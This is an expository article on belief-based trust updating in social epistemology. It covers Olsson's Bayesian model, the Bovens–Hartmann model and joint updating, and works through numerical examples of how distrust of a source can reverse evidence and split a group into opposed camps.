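# How updating trust in sources can turn counter-evidence into support and split a group into opposed camps

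## Judging a source that cannot be checked

In belief-based trust updating, a hearer trusts a source more after it reports something she thought likely, and less after it reports something she thought unlikely. Philosophers and psychologists have studied it with mathematical models, computer simulations and experiments. In some of the models, a hearer comes to regard a source as wrong more often than right, and from then on each of its reports moves her towards the opposite conclusion. A group whose members all start undecided can also split, with some becoming almost certain that a claim is true and others almost certain that it is false.

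This subject belongs to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. It grows out of an old problem about testimony, which is that people rely on others for much of what they believe but often know little about how accurate those others are. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance on social media endorse the claim that childhood vaccination causes autism. Anna thinks the claim is false, but suppose she has no idea how often this acquaintance is right about medicine. She should take the claim more seriously if the acquaintance is well informed, but trust the acquaintance less as a source if the claim is as unlikely as she thinks.

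Jurors can face the same problem. A court will probably only ever hear a witness speak about the single case before it, so jurors have no record of earlier testimony to consult (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024, *Knowledge through social networks*).

Anna's *credence* in the claim is her degree of belief in it, a probability from 0 to 1. The acquaintance's *reliability* is the actual probability that a report from him is true. Anna does not know his reliability, and her estimate of it is her *trust*. This estimate usually covers a range of possible values, some of which may be more likely than others. If Anna thought reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 equally likely, her mean trust would be 0.7.

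### When the reliability is known

Suppose for a moment that Anna did know how reliable the acquaintance was. Bayes' rule would then tell her how far to move. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is her credence before the evidence and P(H | E) her credence after it. P(E | H) is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not-H) the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The same rule is easier to use with odds:

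odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not-H). Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use this form because it makes the direction of change easy to see. A ratio above 1 raises the credence in H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Models of testimony often assume that a source is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. A report that the claim is true then has a likelihood ratio of r / (1 − r), where r is the source's reliability. Suppose Anna's credence in the vaccine claim is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and the acquaintance's reliability is 0.75. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Her odds become 3 to 9, so her credence rises to 0.25, and she still thinks the claim is probably false. A second, independent report from an equally reliable source would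 raise her credence to 0.5, and a third would raise it to 0.75.

Given the right likelihoods, this procedure minimises the expected inaccuracy of a person's beliefs, measured by squared error. But the likelihoods need not be exactly right. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, identified conditions under which people who misjudge their evidence still reach accurate beliefs. The important condition is that they are right about which way the evidence points. The pieces of evidence must also be independent of each other.

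A modest difference in how reliable a hearer assumes her sources to be can reverse her conclusion. Suppose a claim is true, and of 100 independent reports from sources of reliability 0.75, 75 affirm it and 25 deny it. A hearer who underrates the sources and assumes a reliability of 0.6 multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each affirmation and divides them by 1.5 for each denial. The surplus of 50 affirmations multiplies her odds by more than 600 million, so she becomes practically certain that the claim is true. A hearer who assumes 0.4 instead divides her odds by 1.5 for each affirmation and multiplies them by 1.5 for each denial, so the same reports make her practically certain that the claim is false.

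### When the reliability is unknown

The most secure way to learn a source's reliability is to compare its past reports with what turned out to be true. This is *outcome-based trust updating*, which Hahn and colleagues illustrate with a new pregnancy test. Before selling the test, its makers try it on many women, some pregnant and some not, wait for the outcomes, and count the correct and false positives. If, say, 95 of 100 pregnant women and 5 of 100 other women test positive, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. A customer can then rely on the makers' counts and needs no experience of her own with the test.

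The method requires a recurring, observable outcome. Whether Oswald murdered Kennedy is a question about a single event, so nobody can collect a series of such cases and score sources on them. In other cases the outcomes exist, but the source has no record on the matter. A hearer can sometimes use indirect cues instead. Researchers may have found, for instance, that certain speech patterns or eye movements go with lying in people generally. This evidence is still indirectly based on outcomes. It also helps only those who can watch and listen to the speaker, and most people with a view about what climate scientists report have never met one.

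The first of the two remaining options is to assume a reliability and stick to it. Hahn and colleagues use 0.66 in their simulations, which gives every report a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The figure is above one half because people would hardly bother to communicate if what they told each other were not true more often than false. There is also a practical reason, since a hearer who sets her trust at exactly 0.5 gets a likelihood ratio of 1 from every report and learns nothing. A fixed assumption is crude because it gives a crank the same weight as an expert, no matter how many absurd reports the crank makes.

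The second option is belief-based trust updating, in which you judge a source by how plausible you find its claims. If someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you become very slightly more inclined to believe it, but you also come to think the speaker less reliable. A plausible statement would have raised your opinion of the speaker. Some philosophers, including Erik Olsson, who gave the method an exact mathematical form, have defended it as the rational response to testimony of unknown quality. There is also experimental evidence that people do something like it.

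Belief-based updating resembles outcome-based updating, but with a guess in place of the outcome. The makers of the pregnancy test know which women were pregnant, whereas Anna can compare the report only with her own credence. If that credence is badly wrong, she will lower her trust in accurate sources and raise it in inaccurate ones. The strategy is attractive because she can use it even when no other is available.

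Merdes and colleagues adapt an old laboratory task to show how much a hearer has to work out when she cannot check a source. An experimenter picks one of two urns, one with mostly blue chips and the other with mostly red, and the participant must infer which it is from successive draws. In the usual version the participant knows the proportions, so she can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly each chip supports one urn over the other. Without that information, she has to use the same draws to learn both how strong the evidence is and which urn was picked. If she might also be systematically mistaking red for blue, she does not even know which urn a blue chip favours.

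### Sources that are wrong at random, and sources that are reliably wrong

A source can be unreliable in two ways. It may answer as if by tossing a coin, so that its reports have no connection with the truth and its reliability is 0.5. A sensible hearer ignores such a source. Or it may be *anti-reliable*, meaning wrong more often than right, and a hearer who knows this can learn from it by believing the opposite. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer whose recommendation of one car over another is taken by the customer as a reason to prefer the other.

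Anti-reliability does not require dishonesty. Merdes and colleagues mention a measuring instrument with the ends of its scale mixed up, which reads "hot" when it is cold. Such an instrument still has a lawful connection with the temperature, and that is exactly what a coin toss lacks. If Anna begins with a credence of 0.1 and knows her source's reliability, a report that the vaccine claim is true has these effects:

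| Reliability of the source | Likelihood ratio | Anna's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (random) | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 (anti-reliable) | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 (anti-reliable) | 1/9 | 0.01 |

In the last two rows, a report that the claim is true lowers her credence in it. This *reversal* is sensible when the source really is anti-reliable, but it is an error when a hearer has inferred anti-reliability only from the source's repeated disagreement with her. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) connects this error with lasting division in groups, because once trust has fallen far enough, information against a person's view can count in its favour, which keeps opposed groups opposed.

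One could therefore rule out anti-reliability and treat the worst possible source as random. Merdes and colleagues note that this could make people's beliefs more accurate if there are few systematic liars, because it prevents hearers from mistaking honest sources for liars. But a hearer who rules it out can never learn to read the thermometer with the mixed-up scale.

### What "polarisation" refers to

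*Polarisation*, as a state, means that the members of a group hold strongly opposed credences on one claim at one moment. It can be measured in different ways. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine senses of the word, beginning with the distance between the two most extreme opinions. By that measure, a hundred people with credences spaced evenly from 0 to 1 are as polarised as two camps of fifty at the ends, although only the second group has camps. The word can also refer to feelings. Kish Bar-On, Dimant and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling polarization*, focus mainly on "affective" polarisation, the dislike and distrust of political opponents, which is separate from how far apart people's credences are.

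*Divergence* is a process. Two people receive the same evidence and move in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues describe two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white has the stronger position. Alice believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob believes Smith is playing black and concludes the reverse. Neither has reasoned badly. (The same authors call any opposite movement "contrary updating" and keep "divergence" for cases where the two people move further apart. Those are the cases that can produce camps.)

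Different opinions about a source can make the same evidence move two people in opposite directions, as opinions about colours do in the chess example. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and puts a newspaper's reliability at 0.7, while another has a credence of 0.4 and puts it at 0.3. If the newspaper reports that the claim is true, the first person's likelihood ratio is 7/3 and her credence rises to 0.78, while the second person's is 3/7 and his credence falls to 0.22. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives a general condition for this. Shared evidence drives two people apart in this way exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person with the higher credence and below 1 for the person with the lower one. Nielsen and Stewart call this process polarisation, but other papers may use the word differently.

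People can also keep disagreeing without diverging. If two people with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 both give a report a likelihood ratio of 2, they move to 0.95 and 0.33. They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction, and enough such reports would bring them to agreement. A polarised state also does not prove that anyone diverged, since people who have seen different evidence may have reached different conclusions simply by following it.

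The older psychological literature uses *group polarisation* in another sense. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, applies the term to deliberating groups that move further in the direction they already leaned. For example, people who tentatively favour gun control favour it enthusiastically after discussing it together. He attributes this to social influence and to the limited stock of arguments in a like-minded group. Such a group ends in agreement, which is nearly the opposite of a split, although two such groups in one country could form the two camps of a polarised population.

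Psychologists have often taken divergence as a sign of bias. In the best-known case, a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies, and each side became more convinced of its own view. Many later writers have explained results like this by motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to be true. Belief-based trust updating involves no such wish. Anna may have nothing at stake in the vaccine claim, and trust her acquaintance less only because she thinks he is probably wrong. Can people who care only about accuracy end up in opposed camps because of how they judge their sources?

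## How one report changes both belief and trust

Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, philosophers at Lund University, built a model of people who care only about accuracy and who judge their sources in this way. Hearers in the model apply Bayes' rule to every report to revise both their belief in the claim and their trust in whoever made it. The model is best known through Laputa, a program that runs it on networks of communicating agents. The model's core is a pair of equations about one hearer and one source, which *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (Angere and Olsson 2017) derives in full.

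### Olsson's two equations

The hearer has a credence p in the claim, and her trust is a probability distribution over the source's possible reliabilities r, from 0 to 1. This distribution has height τ(r) at r, mean m and variance v, which measures its spread. A hearer with a small v is nearly certain how reliable the source is.

The equations make the usual assumption that a source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, along with three others. First, whether the source speaks does not depend on whether the claim is true or on how reliable the source is, so its silence is not evidence about either. Second, before the report, the hearer's opinion of the source is independent of her opinion of the claim. Third, if she knew that the source's reliability was 0.7, she would give a probability of 0.7 to its reporting a true claim as true. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust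 and the Value of Overconfidence*, take this third assumption from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a person's degree of belief in an event should match what she takes its objective chance to be.

Now the source reports that the claim is true. The probability she gave to this report beforehand was:

Z = pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

The first term covers the case in which the claim is true and the source gets it right. The second covers the case in which the claim is false and the source gets it wrong. Her new credence is the first term's share of the total:

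new credence = pm / Z

This is Bayes' rule with mean trust in the place of a known reliability, so the report has a likelihood ratio of m / (1 − m). The shape of her trust makes no difference to this step, but the report changes that shape:

new τ(r) = τ(r) × [rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)] / Z

The term in square brackets is the probability of the report if the source's reliability is exactly r. Reliabilities that make the report more probable gain weight, and the others lose it. If p is low, low reliabilities gain weight, because a source that is usually wrong is likely to affirm a false claim.

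The hearer treats a report that the claim is false in the same way, as a report that the opposite claim is true, with 1 − p in place of p. If several sources report at once, the hearer treats them as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios. In an example from Olsson (2013), *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, a hearer has a credence of 0.8 and two sources, with mean trust of 0.7 and 0.9, both say the claim is true. Her credence rises to 0.99.

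### What decides the direction of each change

Subtracting the old values from the new ones gives the two shifts:

change in credence = (2m − 1) × p(1 − p) / Z

change in mean trust = (2p − 1) × v / Z

The change in credence is pm/Z − p, which equals p(m − Z)/Z, and m − Z simplifies to (1 − p)(2m − 1). The new mean trust is the average of r over the new distribution. Calculating it requires the average of r², which is v + m². After terms cancel, the new mean is m + (2p − 1)v/Z.

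Z is positive, and so are p(1 − p) and v as long as the hearer is not already certain. The sign of the shift in belief therefore depends only on whether trust, m, is above one half, and the sign of the shift in trust depends only on whether belief, p, is above one half.

Belief and trust each shift in proportion to the hearer's uncertainty about that quantity and to how far the other quantity is from one half. Uncertainty here is measured by variance, which is v for the reliability and p(1 − p) for the claim, if a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A hearer whose v is zero never changes her trust, so she is a *fixed-trust agent*. Both shifts are divided by Z, which makes improbable reports count for more.

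Olsson calls a source trusted if the hearer's mean trust is above 0.5 and distrusted if it is below. A report is expected if her credence in what it says is above 0.5, and surprising if it is below. Leaving out the cases that fall exactly on 0.5, his table of results has four cells:

| | Expected report | Surprising report |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted source** | Current belief strengthened, trust rises | Current belief weakened, trust falls |
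| **Distrusted source** | Current belief weakened, trust rises | Current belief strengthened, trust falls |

The table and the formula agree, although the table describes the hearer's current belief, either that the claim is true or that it is false, and the formula describes her credence in the claim the source reported. For example, a surprising report from a trusted source raises her credence in the claim, which weakens her existing belief that it is false.

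The top row is familiar from everyday life, but the lower left cell looks odder. Suppose you are fairly sure that a restaurant is good, and a man whose recommendations you have learned to distrust recommends it. You become a little less sure about the restaurant and distrust the man a little less. In the lower right cell, he recommends a restaurant you already thought was bad. You become surer that it is bad and distrust him more. This is reversal, the only cell in which a report against the hearer's view strengthens that view. Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, describes the hearer as taking such a report as "evidence to the contrary".

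In an example from the same paper, Mary has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and John has a credence of 0.25. Both start exactly on the dividing line, with a mean trust in a source of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. When the source says that the claim is true, neither changes credence. But Mary expected the report and John did not, so her mean trust rises to about 0.51 and his falls to about 0.49. When the source repeats the report, their credences move apart. Olsson then started Mary's mean trust at 0.54 and John's at 0.46. This time they diverged on the first report, and after twenty rounds Mary was almost certain that the claim was true and John was almost certain that it was false.

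Vallinder and Olsson say this is not just confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, because the hearer treats evidence symmetrically, counting expected reports in favour of the source and surprising ones against it. The shift formula supports them, at least for a single report. Take a hearer with a credence of 0.9, a mean trust of 0.667 and a variance of 0.056. A report that agrees with her raises her trust by 0.07, and a report that disagrees lowers it by 0.12. But she gives agreement a probability of 0.63 and disagreement 0.37, and the two possible changes cancel when weighted by these probabilities, so she cannot expect in advance that her trust will rise.

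### Three hearers and one insistent source

Now suppose Anna's acquaintance keeps posting that childhood vaccination causes autism. Anna again starts with a credence of 0.10 in the claim, and two other readers, Ben and Clara, start at 0.30 and 0.90.

In the equations, each post counts as new evidence, even if the acquaintance is only repeating an earlier one. Olsson admits that this is counterintuitive. He therefore interprets the messages as arguments that nobody in the discussion has put forward before, so in this example each post contains a new argument.

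All three readers start with the same trust, a Beta(2,1) distribution. Its density is 2r, which rises in a straight line from 0 at r = 0 to 2 at r = 1. The mean is 2/3 and the variance is 1/18, or about 0.056. A reader with this trust thinks the acquaintance is probably right more often than wrong, but sees a one in four chance that he is anti-reliable.

For Anna's first report, Z is 0.1 × 0.667 + 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.367. Her new credence is 0.067 / 0.367 = 0.182. Her mean trust changes by (0.2 − 1) × 0.056 / 0.367 = −0.121, to 0.545. She has moved towards the acquaintance's view but trusts him less, as in the top right cell of the table.

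At a mean trust of 0.545, the second report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so her credence rises only slightly, to 0.211. She still finds the claim improbable, so her trust falls again, to 0.468. She now thinks there is a 57 per cent probability that the acquaintance is anti-reliable. The third report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 and begins the reversal, lowering her credence to 0.190. The table gives each reader's credence, with mean trust in brackets, next to that of a fixed-trust agent who starts where Anna does and always trusts the source at 2/3.

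| Reports heard | Anna | Ben | Clara | Fixed-trust agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 (0.667) | 0.300 (0.667) | 0.900 (0.667) | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.182 (0.545) | 0.462 (0.615) | 0.947 (0.737) | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.211 (0.468) | 0.578 (0.606) | 0.981 (0.789) | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.190 (0.410) | 0.678 (0.624) | 0.995 (0.825) | 0.471 |
| 4 | 0.140 (0.358) | 0.778 (0.663) | 0.999 (0.852) | 0.640 |

A fifth report lowers Anna's credence to 0.083. She has now heard five arguments for the claim and none against it, yet she believes it less than she did before the first. A sixth report halves her credence again, to 0.04. The fixed-trust agent doubles its odds with each report and thinks the claim is probably true after four.

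At no point has anyone caught the acquaintance in an error. As it happens, the vaccine claim is false, so she ends up closer to the truth and Ben ends up further from it. The arithmetic would be the same if the claim were true, and then Anna's distrust would have talked her out of a truth that Ben had accepted. (All these figures come from step-by-step updating, which carries the new credence and the new trust forward as if they were independent. They are not quite independent any more, so this is an approximation to exact Bayesian reasoning.)

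### Which crosses one half first

Anna and Ben both begin with a credence below one half and a mean trust above it. As long as this holds, every report that the claim is true raises credence and lowers trust, so both values move toward one half. The outcome depends on which value reaches one half first.

Ben's credence rises above one half while his trust is still above it. After two reports his credence is 0.578 and his trust has only fallen to 0.606. From then on he expects the reports, so they raise his trust, and higher trust makes each report more persuasive. Anna's trust falls below one half while her credence is still below it, so each further report lowers both. Lower trust makes the next report stronger evidence against the claim, and lower credence makes it stronger evidence that the source is anti-reliable. As long as the source keeps saying the same thing, neither trend reverses.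 With this starting trust, the starting credence that separates the two outcomes is about 0.20.

Clara's credence and trust do not work against each other, because both start above one half. The opposite of Anna's conflict arises for someone who thinks a claim 90 per cent likely but whose mean trust in the source is only 1/3, with the same variance. Her numbers mirror Anna's. The first two reports lower her credence to 0.818 and then 0.789, but her trust rises because the source agrees with her. After two reports her trust is 0.532, so the third report raises her credence.

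The variance of trust determines how fast trust can change. Suppose Anna's trust followed the distribution Beta(20,10), which has the same mean of 0.667 but a variance of 0.007 instead of 0.056. The first report would still bring her credence to 0.182, but her trust would fall only to 0.651. After four reports her credence would be 0.56 and her trust still 0.63, so she would be moving towards accepting the claim, as Ben does, rather than rejecting it. This difference would come entirely from how firmly she held her initial opinion of the acquaintance.

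Angere and Olsson show the same thing over fifty reports, using a hearer whose own investigations always give the right answer. She starts with a credence just under 0.14 in a true claim, and they test three differently shaped distributions of her trust in her investigations, each with a mean of 0.67. With the least stable trust, she falls into what they call a "vicious circle", growing ever surer that the claim is false and that her investigations point the wrong way. With the most stable trust, she reaches the truth. With trust of intermediate stability, her credence settles at 0.5, but this requires a very exact balance between credence and trust, and a small change in either would tip her towards one of the other two outcomes.

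As this example shows, a source can be something other than a person. Hearers in the model treat their own experiments, instruments and databases in the same way as testimony. Vallinder and Olsson argue that someone can therefore stop believing a true claim through bad luck. If her investigations are right only 60 per cent of the time, she may get a run of wrong results early on, which lowers both her credence in the claim and her trust in her investigations. If both fall below one half, later correct results will look to her like further mistakes. They call this a "spiral of distrust".

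Vallinder and Olsson suggest that overconfidence can protect a person from the spiral. In their simulations, they set agents' trust in their own investigations 0.1 above the true reliability. This increased the average gain in credence in the truth by 70 per cent when the reliability was 0.6, but by only 19 per cent at 0.7 and 9 per cent at 0.8, where unlucky runs are rarer. One would expect this pattern if overconfidence helped by protecting agents from the spiral. But Vallinder and Olsson concede that it isn't conclusive, because the benefit of extra trust shrinks anyway as trust approaches 1.

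### If an unreliable source can only be random

Anna's reversal requires her to allow that the acquaintance might be anti-reliable. An earlier model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann does not include this possibility. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), they ask how strongly a scientist should believe a hypothesis when the supporting result comes from an instrument of doubtful quality. In their model, the instrument is either perfectly reliable or a *randomiser*, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

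Their instrument tests a consequence of the hypothesis, but the model also fits a source who speaks about the claim directly. Let s be the hearer's probability that the source is reliable. If the claim is true, a positive report has a probability of s + (1 − s)a, since a reliable source is certain to give one and a randomiser may. If the claim is false, only a randomiser could give it, so the probability is (1 − s)a. Dividing the first by the second gives:

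likelihood ratio = 1 + s / [(1 − s)a]

The fraction cannot be negative, so the ratio never falls below 1, and a positive report never counts as evidence against the claim, however low trust in the source is. As s falls towards zero, the ratio approaches 1 and the reports have less and less effect on belief.

In this model, trust still depends on belief. A positive report raises s exactly when the hearer's credence in the claim is above a. If a is 0.5, this is Olsson's rule. If a is 0.1, a positive report can raise trust even when the hearer thinks the claim is only 20 per cent likely to be true, because a randomiser would rarely give that report.

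We can also apply this model to Anna. With s at 1/3 and a at 0.5, the first report has a likelihood ratio of 2, as before. Her credence rises to 0.182, 0.211, 0.222 and 0.228 after the first four reports, then levels off at about 0.23. By the fourth report, her probability that the acquaintance is reliable has fallen below 1 per cent, so his further reports barely change her credence, which stays above the 0.10 she started from.

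When a is 0.5, the Bovens–Hartmann model is equivalent to Olsson's with all the hearer's trust placed on two reliabilities, 1 and 0.5. Anna's trust then has the same mean and variance as Beta(2,1), so the first two credences must match those in Olsson's model. The credences differ at the third report because Beta(2,1), unlike the two-point distribution, has some weight below 0.5, and that weight can grow. Anna's reversal therefore comes from this part of her trust, even though it starts as only a quarter of the total.

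This calculation updates after each report, as Merdes and colleagues did when they adapted the model for simulations. Bovens and Hartmann instead weigh all the reports from an instrument together, and they prove that another positive report from it always adds some support. When reports are weighed together in their model, one positive and one negative report about the same claim prove that the source is a randomiser, because a perfectly reliable source never contradicts itself. The hearer then returns to her original credence. In Olsson's model, a mixed record is compatible with many degrees of reliability.

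In François Claveau's model, which Osimani and Landes mention in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, an unreliable source is biased and gives a positive report no matter what. If the hearer is sure the source is of this kind, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so here too distrust can only take away the report's force. Merdes and colleagues point out that one could easily add a third type of source to the Bovens–Hartmann model, a systematic liar. If the liar is always wrong, a positive report lowers credence whenever the hearer thinks a liar more likely than a reliable source. Reversal therefore does not depend on the details of Olsson's equations, and can occur in any of these models once the hearer takes seriously the possibility that a source is systematically wrong.

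### Reversal, discounting and ignoring

"Not trusting" a source can mean several things, which affect belief differently. To *discount* a report is to give it less weight than before but still move toward the claim it supports. Anna discounts the second report, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, compared with 2 for the first. To *ignore* a report is to give it a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the belief unchanged. In a *reversal*, the ratio is below 1, so belief moves away from the claim the report supports.

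Trust can therefore fall without causing a reversal. Anna's trust falls after each of the first two reports, but both still raise her credence. The reversal comes when her mean trust drops below 0.5, and it need not feel dramatic to her, since the likelihood ratio only goes from 1.2 for the second report to 0.88 for the third.

Over many reports, however, the difference is large. If Anna had started to ignore the acquaintance after his second post, she would have stayed at 0.211. She would still have disagreed with Ben, but later posts could not have moved her further from him. With reversal, the same posts that persuade Ben of the claim make Anna doubt it more, so the gap between them grows with every post.

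To find out which of these a person is doing, one has to measure her credence in the claim before and after the report, not just ask whether she trusts the source. Even a fall in credence does not prove that she thinks the source anti-reliable. Merdes and colleagues note that she may instead be arguing from ignorance. If an expert offers only a weak argument for a claim, the person may reasonably conclude that there is no better one and believe the claim less, while trusting the expert as much as before.

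## What exact Bayesian reasoning would do instead

Anna turned against the vaccine claim under *step-by-step updating*, which treats her belief and her trust as independent after every post. *Joint updating* keeps track of how the two depend on each other. If Anna updates jointly, the same posts never turn her against the claim.

### The correlation that gets lost

After the acquaintance's first post, Anna's credence is 0.182 and her mean trust is 0.545. Both numbers are right, but they don't show that her trust in him should now depend on whether the claim is true. Her mean trust should be 0.75 if it is true, since he has then been right once, and 0.5 if it is false, since he has then been wrong once. The 0.545 is the average of these two values, weighted by her credence in each case. Before the post, her mean trust was 0.667 whether the claim was true or not.

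Merdes and colleagues explain this as a general feature of causes that share an effect. The acquaintance's post depends on both whether the claim is true and how reliable he is. These are independent at first but become correlated once Anna has seen the post.

The correlation affects how much the second post should count. The post has probability 0.75 if the claim is true, because the source has then already been right once, and 0.5 if the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Step-by-step updating uses the average trust of 0.545 in both cases and gets a ratio of 0.545 / 0.455, or 1.2, which is too low. For Clara, who started at 0.90, the ratio is too high. Her average trust after the first post is 0.737, so step-by-step updating gives 2.8, when the correct ratio is still 1.5. The method gives too little weight to reports the hearer finds surprising and too much to reports she expects.

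Step-by-step updating also makes the order of the reports matter. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.5 and the same Beta(2,1) trust as Anna, then hears one source affirm a claim four times and deny it four times. Joint updating leaves her at 0.5 whatever the order, but step-by-step updating leaves her at 0.66 if the affirmations come first and at 0.34 if the denials come first. After four affirmations she is 97 per cent sure of the claim, so the denials lower her trust in the source more than they should, and each further denial has less force.

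Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see this order dependence as rational, which seems right because the eight reports contain the same information in either order.

### Anna's posts recalculated

Joint updating asks how probable the whole series of reports is if the claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false. A source of reliability r affirms a true claim n times in a row with probability rⁿ, and a false claim with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Anna doesn't know r, so she averages over her trust distribution, which has the density 2r:

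P(n affirmations | true) = ∫ rⁿ × 2r dr = 2 / (n + 2)

P(n affirmations | false) = ∫ (1 − r)ⁿ × 2r dr = 2 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)]

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of n + 1. One post doubles her original odds, and two posts triple them. The table compares the three readers' credences under the two methods.

| Reports heard | Anna, step by step | Anna, joint | Ben, step by step | Ben, joint | Clara, step by step | Clara, joint |
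|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.578 | 0.563 | 0.981 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.308 | 0.678 | 0.632 | 0.995 | 0.973 |
| 4 | 0.140 | 0.357 | 0.778 | 0.682 | 0.999 | 0.978 |

The methods agree on the first report because there is no correlation to lose yet. After that, Anna's exact credence keeps rising and reaches 0.5 at the eighth post. It rises slowly because she would also expect a long run of affirmations from someone who is systematically wrong about a false claim. Each post is therefore weaker evidence than the one before, with likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 for the first four. Ben and Clara also end up less certain than they would under step-by-step updating.

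Anna's mean trust still falls under joint updating, to 0.545 after one post, 0.500 after two and 0.487 after three. By then she thinks the acquaintance is slightly more likely to be wrong than right in general, yet his fourth post raises her credence in the claim from 0.308 to 0.357. This could not happen in Olsson's equations, where the direction of the change depends only on whether mean trust is above one half. In the exact calculation, the direction depends on whether the next post is more probable if the claim is true or if it is false. If the claim is true, the acquaintance has been right three times, and the probability that he will affirm it again is 0.83. If it is false, he has been wrong three times and the probability is 0.67, so the fourth post supports the claim.

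Merdes and colleagues point out that you can calculate Anna's exact credence from the number of posts and her original trust, without working out how reliable she now thinks the acquaintance is. They call the reliability she has learned "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is a by-product with no separate effect on her belief in the claim. They see this as a serious defect. People revise their trust so that they can judge later reports better, but under joint updating the original trust distribution governs the weight of every report, and its influence does not fade as reports accumulate.

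The argument is sound for one source speaking about one claim. It needs qualifying when the source speaks about several claims, because what Anna learns about him from one claim affects how she should interpret what he says about the next.

### Hearers with the same trust move in the same direction

The calculation also works for mixed reports and for any trust distribution τ(r). If a source affirms a claim k times and denies it d times, then:

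likelihood ratio = ∫ rᵏ(1 − r)ᵈ τ(r) dr / ∫ (1 − r)ᵏrᵈ τ(r) dr

The hearer's credence in the claim does not appear in this formula. Two hearers who start with the same trust distribution must therefore multiply their odds by the same number, however much they disagree about the claim, so reports that raise one hearer's credence also raise the other's.

With joint updating, therefore, disagreeing about the claim does not lead people to disagree about which way the reports point. Anna and Ben, who started with the same trust, moved apart only because of the approximation.

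Jern and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind using *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams with arrows running from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Suppose two people agree on the diagram and all its conditional probabilities but may disagree about the starting probabilities of the *root nodes*, the variables that no arrow points to. The same evidence can move their beliefs about the hypothesis in opposite directions only if some path runs from a root node to the evidence without passing through the hypothesis.

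A source's reliability is a background variable of this kind, since it affects what the source reports but not whether the claim is true. Two exact reasoners can therefore diverge after hearing one source's reports about one claim, but only if they already disagree about how reliable the source is.

### Moving together without agreeing

Moving in the same direction does not guarantee that two people will ever agree. With Beta(2,1) trust, the formula for mixed reports simplifies to:

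likelihood ratio = (k + 1) / (d + 1)

Suppose that 70 per cent of a source's reports affirm a claim and 30 per cent deny it. After 10 reports the likelihood ratio is 8/4, or 2. After 100 it is 71/31, or 2.29, and it never exceeds 7/3, however many more reports arrive. Anna's credence therefore rises from 0.10 towards a limit of 0.206, and Clara's from 0.90 towards 0.955. Even if they share unlimited evidence and interpret it perfectly, the gap between them only narrows from 0.80 to about 0.75.

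Anna and Clara both become certain from the reports that the source affirms this claim 70 per cent of the time. Either the claim is true and the source's reliability is 0.7, or the claim is false and its reliability is 0.3. Further reports cannot show which, because they are equally likely under both explanations, so the answer depends on what Anna and Clara thought at the start. Their trust distribution has a height of 1.4 at 0.7 and 0.6 at 0.3, and the ratio of these heights is the factor of 7/3.

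If they knew that the source's reliability was 0.7, they would come to agree, because the surplus of 40 affirmations after 100 reports would multiply their odds by about 500 trillion. They would also come to agree if they were certain only that the source was not anti-reliable, since that would rule out the second explanation.

The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study a more general form of this problem in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. They show that agreement after enough shared evidence, which had commonly been assumed, depends heavily on people being certain what the evidence means. In their model, two people watch an endless series of public signals about an unknown state of the world, and each is unsure how often each signal would appear in each state. If both people consider every frequency possible, their final beliefs depend on their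 starting odds and on how probable each of them thought the observed frequency was in each state. The factor of 7/3 is an example of this rule.

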